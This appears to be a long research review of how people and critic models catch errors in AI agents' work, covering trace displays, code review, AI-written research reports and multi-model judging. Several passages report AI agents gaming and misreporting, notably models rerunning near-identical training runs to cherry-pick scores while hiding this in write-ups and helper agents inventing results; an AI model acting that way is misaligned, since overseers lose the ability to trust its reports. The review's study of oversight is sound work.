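| What went wrong | Noticed without chart | Noticed with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
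| Non-fiction books never reached their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews again with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place on a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All reviews | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Gains were largest when the error changed the chart's shape. One participant saw branches leading to the first and second sheets but none to the third. In that run and the one with the news articles, the error was in the written request, which the agent had followed. The chart helped little with the CV because the step that checked locations was in the right place but got the location wrong.

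Even with the chart on the screen, people often misjudged runs when they didn't cross-check, meaning compare information from different sources, such as the request and the output. Wu and colleagues watched recordings of the sessions and found that people who cross-checked judged 17 of 23 runs correctly. Those who looked at both the output and the chart without comparing sources judged 4 of 8 correctly. Those who looked only at the output were right on 1 of 10, and those who looked only at the chart were right on 0 of 2.

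Of the 17 successes, 11 came from the 13 cross-checkers who had the chart and 6 from the 10 who didn't, so comparing sources seems to help either way. But nobody assigned people to cross-check. Careful reviewers may do more of it, and someone who has already spotted something odd will naturally compare sources.

### Can both results be right?

The flowchart had the lowest catch rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, while a similar-looking chart more than doubled the share of correct judgments in the other study. But the comparisons were different. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared their flowchart with other summaries, and everyone could open the full trace. In the other study, people without the chart had no detailed record of the steps to consult.

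The errors also differed. A chart makes it easy to see a missing or misdirected step, but much harder to see a wrong detail inside a step. Many of the web agent's errors were wrong details, such as an estimated price. At the investment firm, a chart could show an analyst that the agent never opened the latest filing. If the agent opened the filing but copied the wrong row, the analyst would see the error only by opening that step and comparing the figure with the page.

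The study by Wu and colleagues also could not measure false alarms, because every run contained an error. A participant who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, so some of the chart's advantage could come from making people more suspicious in general.

The results also hardly conflict, because the samples are small. The chart's 35-point advantage has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 62 points, and that calculation treats the 46 sessions as independent even though only 20 people took part. The new interface for Magentic-UI didn't change the catch rate, with an interval of about 28 points either way. Both studies fit a true gain of 15 or 20 points, but they also fit a large gain from the chart and none from the interface.

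People seem to miss errors often in finished runs, and a display probably helps most when it leads them to compare the result with the request and the source. Both studies are too small to show which display design is best.

### What people add to an AI working alone

There is much more evidence on whether people and AI do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

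People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone in the experiment, the people or the AI. The combination therefore did not do worse than both, although Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the result that way.

Neither comparison measures added accuracy, which is the gain over the AI's unreviewed work. Splitting the experiments by whether the AI or people performed better alone comes closer to measuring it. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone in experiments where the AI was better. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone.

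One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same kind of interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% accuracy and people working with the AI reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. In classifying bird photographs, people alone reached 81% and the combination reached 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

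As with edits to plans, false alarms cost more as the AI improves. Take the rates from the ordinary trace, where people caught 54% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones, and assume that they fix every error they catch and spoil every answer they reject. If half of 100 answers are wrong, review adds about 23 correct answers. If only ten are wrong, it fixes about five and spoils seven or eight, so accuracy falls. (With two false alarms in 24, the 8% is very uncertain, and a sensible reviewer would check a source before changing anything.)

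The experiments ended in mid-2023, and most of them involved older kinds of AI and a choice between fixed options. A 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step.

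Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was only a correlation, but it fits the case for asking reviewers to check something specific, such as whether a figure matches the filing it came from, rather than whether the whole report seems right.

### When finished code arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers have reviewed each other's finished changes for decades, and AI has sharply increased the number of changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

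Output per developer doubled. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Before the increase, about 11 of every 100 changes went without human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. This suggests that people had less time for each change, but it does not prove that they stopped reading, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

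Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) stayed flat or fell slightly. From this, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The result does not prove that human review had been adding little.

A revert shows that someone noticed a problem after a change went in and withdrew the change. Counting reverts misses bugs that nobody has found yet, bugs that developers fix with another change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The researchers also looked for follow-up fixes and found no sign of an increase after AI-written changes, but they could not see which files each fix touched.

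Measuring reverts as a share of changes also hides growth in their number. If 2% of changes need reverting, 100 changes include two faulty ones and 310 include about six. About three times as many faults got past review, even though the rate stayed the same.

Reverts also depend on human attention, which was running short. When fewer people read the code, fewer are likely to notice a fault and undo it, so the revert rate could stay flat while undiscovered faults increased. To measure what share of faults its reviewers catch, the company would have to plant known faults in a sample of changes, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before release.

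## In research done by AI, do the data or the conclusions fail more often?

A reviewer who can't check everything in a report needs to know which parts are most likely to be wrong. Reports written by AI research systems contain computed results, facts from the literature and conclusions drawn from both. Scientists can check each kind of statement separately and compare how often each is wrong.

Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question, spends up to 12 hours analysing data and searching the literature, and writes a report on its findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three of the system's reports as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers that the system had cited.

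| Type of statement | What the grader did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the claim was a reasonable inference from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

Mitchener and colleagues report the percentages and the total, and only these counts fit both. They do not say how many scientists did the grading.

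Conclusions failed almost three times as often as data. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although with only 19 conclusions, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But the reports contained far more data statements, so each type accounted for eight errors, and a perfect check of either would raise overall accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. Checking the data would mean repeating 55 analyses, which could take 110 hours at the two hours per analysis that Mitchener and colleagues assume elsewhere, while a reviewer could judge the 19 conclusions mostly by reading.

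The 57.9% figure probably overstates the accuracy of the conclusions. Graders of synthesis statements were told to assume that the facts behind each one were correct, so only faults in the reasoning lowered the figure. If each conclusion rested on two data statements with independent errors, only about 42% of conclusions would both follow from their data and rest on correct data.

But some graders may have been strict. In one example, a type of fat made up 31.0% of certain membrane fats in the brains of cooled mice and 30.0% in the brains of mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the shift could help protect membranes in the cold. The grader marked this as refuted because the change was small and untreated mice fell in between, but also wrote, "We just don't have enough information." A lack of information leaves the conclusion unproven, which is a fault in a scientific report, but it doesn't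 make the conclusion false.

The scores are also a year old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford study that retested 50 well-known findings about language models. Most had failed or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. The gap between data and conclusions in Kosmos's reports therefore needs to be confirmed in newer systems.

### Wrong facts, faulty inferences and overclaims

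A conclusion can rest on a wrong fact, fail to follow from true facts, or claim more than the facts support. Weaker wording can fix a conclusion that claims too much, but one that doesn't follow from the facts needs to be replaced or supported with new evidence.

Suppose the investment firm's system concludes that a price increase raised a company's profit:

| Fault | What actually happened | Would comparing the profit figures with the filings reveal it? |
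|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Profit fell, but the model read the wrong column | Yes |
| Faulty inference | Profit rose before the price increase took effect | No |
| Overclaim | Profit rose in the only region the model examined, out of four | No |

Kosmos made more than one kind of error when it studied the cooled mice. In one analysis, it mixed up the values for some animals, which made a weak correlation look very strong. A grader found this factual error by repeating the analysis.

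Kosmos also found signs that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It ruled out the possibility that cells were making more of them from scratch because the amounts of raw materials and products were not strongly correlated. But as Mitchener and colleagues point out, the dataset recorded how much of each substance was present, and settling the question would require measuring how fast cells were making nucleotides. A reviewer could confirm every number in the analysis without noticing this problem.

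### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Wrong facts can pass a simple check of the data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 135 papers that nine AI agents had written on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the papers for integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

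A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The reviewer has to find out which run produced each number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that does some of this by comparing the text around a number with the labels in the agent's result files. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 came from the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, and most of the others were also traceable. A reviewer who treated every uncertified number as wrong would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

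Tracing a number to its source also leaves open whether the experiment was any good.

### Working code and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has shifted from what it had seen before. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

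The agents completed all the engineering, including debugging their computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote full papers. Both original authors rejected the results, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data-shift paper 1 out of 6. They criticized poorly justified choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The data-shift agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. Even if the experiments were free of errors, they did not support that conclusion.

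Checking the reported results would have caught little. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the record of their model calls, and found no case where the agents misrepresented experiments or data to support a better conclusion. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. This is much better than what Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in the papers they studied, perhaps because of those instructions, though the agents and tasks also differed.

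The faults became visible in the conclusions, but many began much earlier. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The data-shift agent used weak tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, and never changed direction again in the 110 hours left before its original deadline. A reviewer of the final paper could see that it had too little evidence, but fixing this would have meant redoing much of the project. Someone who reviewed the choice of experiments on the first day might have saved more of the work, although the study did not test this.

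Finding the faults was also not enough to fix them. The agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified. One pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not prove that no statistic would work. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which can correct an overclaim but can't fix a small, badly chosen experiment.

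Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. A repeat of the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, including experiments that were too small. However, that agent did find a real dataset with a shift.

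### When the best run becomes the result

A correct number can mislead because of how an agent chose it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method comparable to a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

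Both models reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

The effect of choosing the best run is easy to estimate. If scores vary randomly around a true average μ with standard deviation σ, and follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

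best of k runs = μ + m_k × σ

where m_k is about 1.2 for five runs, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for twenty. Suppose a useless method has a standard deviation of one point from run to run. An agent that tries it ten times and reports the best score will typically show an improvement of 1.5 points.

A reviewer who traces that score to its source will find a real run with the right method and a matching result. To detect the overclaim, the reviewer needs to know how many runs the agent made or ask for the average of several new ones. The number of runs may appear only in the trace, where people struggle to find errors.

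The write-ups also described the methods' mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged earlier work that the methods drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Later models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still fell short of it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, did not mention that it had based its method on existing work.

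### A right answer for the wrong reason

Checking the final answer can miss a faulty inference too. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to use a physics simulation to rediscover a known measurement for telling particles apart. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 3 of 8 with two other models, agents reached a result that looked right, but their reasoning was incorrect and broke down when conditions changed. One agent defended its choice of measurement with physics that contradicted its own data.

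Such a result might be good enough if the user only needs it under the conditions tested. It becomes an error when somebody uses the explanation to predict what will happen under other conditions.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proposes a test of whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence. The tester runs the agent again on edited versions of the data. An agent that follows the evidence should keep its answer if the edit leaves the supported answer unchanged, withhold it if the edit removes the support for any answer, and change it if the edit makes a different answer correct.

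The investment firm could try this on its own system by swapping the profits from before and after the price increase. If the report still described the pricing decision as a success, that conclusion was not based on the figures. The test would not catch every bad inference, because a system could use the figures and still mistake timing for cause.

An AI agent's report can look complete even when its conclusion is wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated versions of real laboratories, sorted 126 runs by comparing their reports with hidden correct answers. Of the reports, 43 were correct, 69 were plausible but wrong and six were incomplete. The other eight runs produced no report. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so it doesn't show how often agents fail, but most of the failures in it were plausible reports with wrong conclusions.

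### Does guidance at each stage help?

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) was an early attempt to measure the value of human guidance. It describes a system that takes a research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written paper. In one mode the system worked alone, and in the other a researcher reviewed the output of every stage and either approved it or gave the agents advice and asked them to repeat the stage.

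Outside reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the guided papers 4.38. Accepted papers at a leading machine learning conference averaged about 5.9. On four-point scales, guidance raised ratings of quality by 0.75 and of soundness, which covers how well a paper supports its claims, by 0.48. Ratings of significance and contribution barely changed. The researchers who guided the agents reported difficulty getting them to do exactly what they had envisioned.

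These scores are dated, since they come from GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. The comparison was also small, and it can't show which stage benefited most because people gave advice after every stage.

A newer comparison, *PaperClaw* (2026), found no overall difference between autonomous and human-guided papers. An AI judge gave 7.0 to one of each, and 3.0 to an autonomous draft that had stalled before producing results. *PaperClaw* concludes that guidance mainly helps the weakest runs. That is plausible, but the comparison included only a few papers, and they were on different topics.

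AI judges may also be least reliable at assessing a paper's reasoning, which matters most here. *Agent Laboratory* found that automated reviewers gave its autonomous papers 6.1 on average, 2.3 points more than people did. *Agon* (2026) describes a similar gap in another system's papers, which AI reviewers scored at 7.73 and human experts at 6.01. The two groups almost agreed on code quality and disagreed most on scientific rigour and writing. An AI judge could therefore miss the improvement when a person corrects a paper's reasoning.

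*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement on ten machine learning topics, including one with advice only before the experiments and one with advice only after them. Human help with a few important decisions, such as the hypothesis and the design of the experiment, consistently beat both full autonomy and human approval of every step.

This fits the failures in the two rejected projects, where agents settled too early on weak experiments. But *Agon* points out that the human interventions were scripted, so they show that expert advice at a chosen point can help, not that a researcher watching the work would notice the problem and give the right advice.

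### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a program can check whether a conclusion follows. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, and nobody has to read the steps to confirm it. The data-shift agent's argument would fail such a check because the failure of six statistics does not prove that every possible statistic would fail.

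A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. A model might define a term so that the theorem is easier than intended, or prove a special case and describe it as the general result. But the statement is often a few lines long, while the proof may run to thousands, so a reviewer can concentrate on the conclusion and leave the steps to the checker.

Most research has no equivalent rules for deciding when the evidence is strong enough. In the report about Boeing, a program could check whether two cost figures imply an 8.3% increase. Judging whether supply chains caused the increase would take someone who knows the company, and probably more evidence than the filing contains.

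## When should a second model review, and how much does it add?

Coding is a good place to measure what a critic model adds because a reviewer can run a program and see whether it does what the user asked, even though few programs come with a formal proof. Unlike the reward models that developers use to score steps in training, a critic reports what is wrong, so the first model can try to fix it.

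### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs its tool calls and decides when the work is finished. The study tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs such as configuring a server, and SWE-bench Verified asks for fixes to reported bugs in open-source Python projects. Automatic tests graded the work on both benchmarks.

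Two designs told the agent at the start to run and inspect its work. Three reminded it to do so after each edit or every third turn. Eight stopped it when it tried to finish. Some of these completion gates asked the agent to reread or run its changes, and others said a check had found the task incomplete, although none had taken place. The remaining four sent the finished work to a critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost less per token than six of the seven models it reviewed. The critic started in a fresh session, listed the task's requirements, ran its own tests and reported any faults, but could not edit the work. The agent then had one chance to fix the faults.

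Without added checks, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for each group of designs, with the range in brackets.

| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2.3 (1.2 to 3.3) | 1.4 (−1.1 to 3.9) | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
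| Reminders during the work | 4.2 (3.5 to 5.4) | 2.1 (−0.3 to 3.6) | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Gates at completion | 3.6 (0.7 to 6.0) | 2.6 (−0.5 to 6.2) | up to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic before acceptance | 7.7 (5.9 to 9.5) | 5.4 (3.9 to 6.6) | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

These averages hide large differences between models. With one critic design, Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 2.4 on Terminal-Bench.

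Reminding agents to check their work is the least resource-intensive way to improve results. Without reminders on Terminal-Bench, the agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again. With reminders, they solved more tasks on average and wrote 14% to 25% less.

### Who reviewed mattered more than when

The agent checks its own work with both reminders and completion gates, and their average gains differ by less than a point on either benchmark. Completion gates and the critic both act when the agent has finished or nearly finished, yet the critic's gain was about twice as large. The study is therefore better evidence about who should review than about when. It did not test a separate critic partway through, so it cannot show whether an earlier critic would do better or worse.

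One Terminal-Bench task shows what a separate reviewer can contribute. An agent running MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. Without a critic, the agent's pattern passed all 39 of the agent's own final tests and failed the benchmark's. In another run, the critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. (A completion gate also led MiniMax-M2.5 to find this fault by itself, so self-checking can work.)

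Besides using the same reviewer, the gates had the disadvantage of sending the same message whether the work was right or wrong. The agent had to find any fault without help and could damage work that was already correct. After one gate, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test pages to a website it had set up, left them there and failed the task. The gates that falsely reported a failed check did best on SWE-bench Verified, where one of them came close to the best critic. But they cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no added check, because the agents did much more work after the message.

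The critic also had much longer instructions than the agents. It had to look for places where a solution that seemed to pass would still be wrong, and to treat a requirement as met only after a test confirmed it. Some of the gain may come from those instructions or from the fresh session. Zhang and colleagues did not run each agent's own model in a fresh session with the same instructions, a comparison that would have shown how much a different model adds.

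A correct finding helps only if the agent has time to fix the fault. In one run, the critic showed that a program failed to clean up after a user cancelled it, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing this, so the finding added no accuracy.

### Should the critic see how the agent worked?

Two of the critic designs showed the critic only the task and the agent's changes. The other two also showed it the trace, including the agent's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a playable game. People compared the results without knowing which design had produced them. A VisualBench score is the percentage of comparisons won against work without added checks, minus the percentage lost.

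| What the critic saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | VisualBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | 5.9 and 6.9 | 5.1 and 6.6 | 21.2 and 23.8 |
| Task, changes and trace | 8.4 and 9.5 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 13.2 and 21.6 |

The trace seemed to help on Terminal-Bench, hurt on VisualBench, and make little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The Terminal-Bench gap is smaller than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues measured the 5.9-point gain from a higher starting score than the others. Designs with the trace solved an average of 64.1% of tasks, and those without it solved 62.4%. With about 30 tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance.

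A critic can use a trace to see which checks the agent skipped, but the trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as a sensible-looking process does for people. Including the trace raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic the requirements and the changes by default, which seems reasonable given the added cost and mixed results.

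SWE-bench Verified also has faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set of 500. One test required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned, so a correct program could fail and a critic could not know why. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

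These faults probably distort comparisons between designs less than they distort the scores themselves, because every design was tested on the same tasks. They could still make a critic's contribution look smaller than it is, since a good repair gets no credit if the test for that task rejects correct programs.

### Why a finished program suits a late review

A critic that can run a finished program can catch a mistake without seeing when or how the agent made it. In another Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. The critic ran both versions on a payment that took an account below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original did not. The extra character broke the file's format.

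An unfinished program is harder to judge by running it. It may crash only because the agent has not written the rest yet, so a critic that runs it early could raise many false alarms.

A written report has no equivalent test, so a second model would need the filings and would have to repeat each calculation. Zhang and colleagues similarly tell the critic to "RECOMPUTE the expected answer INDEPENDENTLY" instead of following the agent's method. Recomputing works for calculations but not for judgments, so the gains on code may not carry over to reports.

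### Reviewing work in progress

Other experiments have had a reviewer step in partway through a task. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused an agent's program as it ran and let a reviewer keep the program, change the next tool call or replace the rest. Of 20 tasks involving files, the agent finished 13 without reviews, 15 or 16 with a reviewer that reasoned before answering, and 10 to 13 with a fast reviewer that did not.

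Frequent reviews could also do harm. In two failed runs, one review produced a repair that would have worked, but a later review replaced it before it could finish. On 585 tasks in everyday apps, the agent completed 416 with reviews and 414 without. On 87 simulated household tasks, reasoning reviews raised successes from 85 to 87 but used about 30 times as many output tokens. The reviewer and the agent came from the same model family, so these results show more about extra reasoning than about a second opinion.

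A system can save tokens by screening every intermediate result and fully reviewing only the doubtful ones. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a model that can only choose among fixed options, to pass each result or send it to a language model for review. The screen detected 91% to 95% of planted errors, though these are often easier to spot than natural ones. The combination used 15% to 22% fewer tokens than having a language model judge every result. The whole system's accuracy was within 1.34 points of an existing system's, so its main benefit was lower token use.

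Neither study tests the same critic on the same task both midway and at the end, so we mostly have to infer the best time for a second model to review from how easy the work is to judge at each point.

### More critics or more rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the review on Terminal-Bench, either by sending the revised work back to the critic or by having several critics review the same version.

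| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first critic added 5.9 points, and the next three together added 3.1. Four critics cost less than four rounds because the agent revised its work only once, after receiving all their findings.

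A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. False alarms may partly explain the drop, since each extra review is another chance to object to correct work. If four critics each independently objected to 5% of correct programs, together they would send back about 19% of them.

### When a discussion loses the right answer

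In some systems, models discuss an answer instead of one model reviewing it. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines one run of ChatEval, where three agents with different roles discuss a question for two rounds and a fourth extracts the final answer. The questions were grade-school word problems, and all the agents used GPT-4.1.

For 371 problems, the researchers could compare the first agent's opening answer with the final one:

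| Opening answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong | 6 | 15 |

The share of correct answers fell from 94% to 86%. The system corrected 29% of the wrong opening answers and lost only 10% of the right ones, but there were far more right ones to lose. At those rates, the process would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 74% of the opening answers were right. (That threshold is rough, because only 21 opening answers were wrong.)

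The discussion itself did not cause every loss. One problem asked how many pieces of fruit were left from three apples, five bananas and six oranges after someone ate two. Every agent that replied, including the last, answered 12, but the final output was 10. Ordinary code that compares the final output with the agents' last answers could catch this kind of loss.

ChatEval averaged 74.9% across ten benchmarks, lower than a single agent's 76.7%, and used more than four times as many tokens. But it gained 22 points on a test of following detailed instructions, where extra reviews may catch a missed requirement.

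Fu and colleagues also tested a version of AutoGen in which one agent wrote answers and a critic without tools commented on them for up to five rounds. This version averaged 67.9%, almost nine points below the single agent, and scored 18% on hard competition mathematics, compared with the single agent's 49%. Zhang and colleagues' critic could run the work and had to base its objections on what it observed, which may explain why it helped and the AutoGen critic did not. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

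### Does the critic have to be a different model?

A copy of the model that did the work might overlook the same errors, which is the usual reason for choosing a different model to review it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, and each contained five planted errors.

Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair may have scored higher because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from a third company, did no better than Opus. Asking Opus to review again in the same session lowered its score.

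This evidence is weak because the mixed pair's result was among the best of several possible pairings, and Song could not verify the records of the Opus reviews against the original output. The result does fit the coding experiment, in which a fresh reviewer did better than repeated self-checking.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Models acting as judges marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves, so they overrated weaker models.

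Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose two models judge the same false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. The share that both accept is

F = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they coincide completely. The second model catches a share 1 − F/p1 of the first model's mistakes. In the invented cases below, the first model accepts 20% of false claims.

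| Second model | p2 | ρ | Both accept | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the first model's | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |

A reviewer from the same family as the original model, but more accurate, is a better choice than one from another family that is only as accurate as the original. A reviewer from another family that is less accurate than the original is the worst of the three.

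Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations on 15 open models, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's internal activity and judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to choose a reviewer by company. The study used fixed claims, and errors may overlap more when one model reviews text that another has written.

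Zhang and colleagues' results do not show a clear benefit from using a critic from a different model family either. On Terminal-Bench, their Qwen critic improved the scores of the two Qwen agents by an average of 12.6 points and those of the other five agents by 5.7. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen agents gained 2.6 points and the others 6.6.

### Why large panels add little

Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can do. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

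n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels on products sold online, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, so the panel was worth about 2.6 votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges at 2.2 to 2.5 votes on three sets of data.

The two studies differ on whether a panel is worth using over its best judge. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every judge in it, while in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel every time. The result could depend on how much better the best judge is than the others, since weaker judges can outvote it in an ordinary majority vote. Finding out which judge is best also takes some labelled data.

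Adding more copies of the same model as reviewers helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model judged 46.3% of cases correctly alone and 48.2% as a panel of five copies. Voting solved the Towers of Hanoi because most errors on its tiny steps were independent, which is seldom true of errors in judging a whole piece of work.

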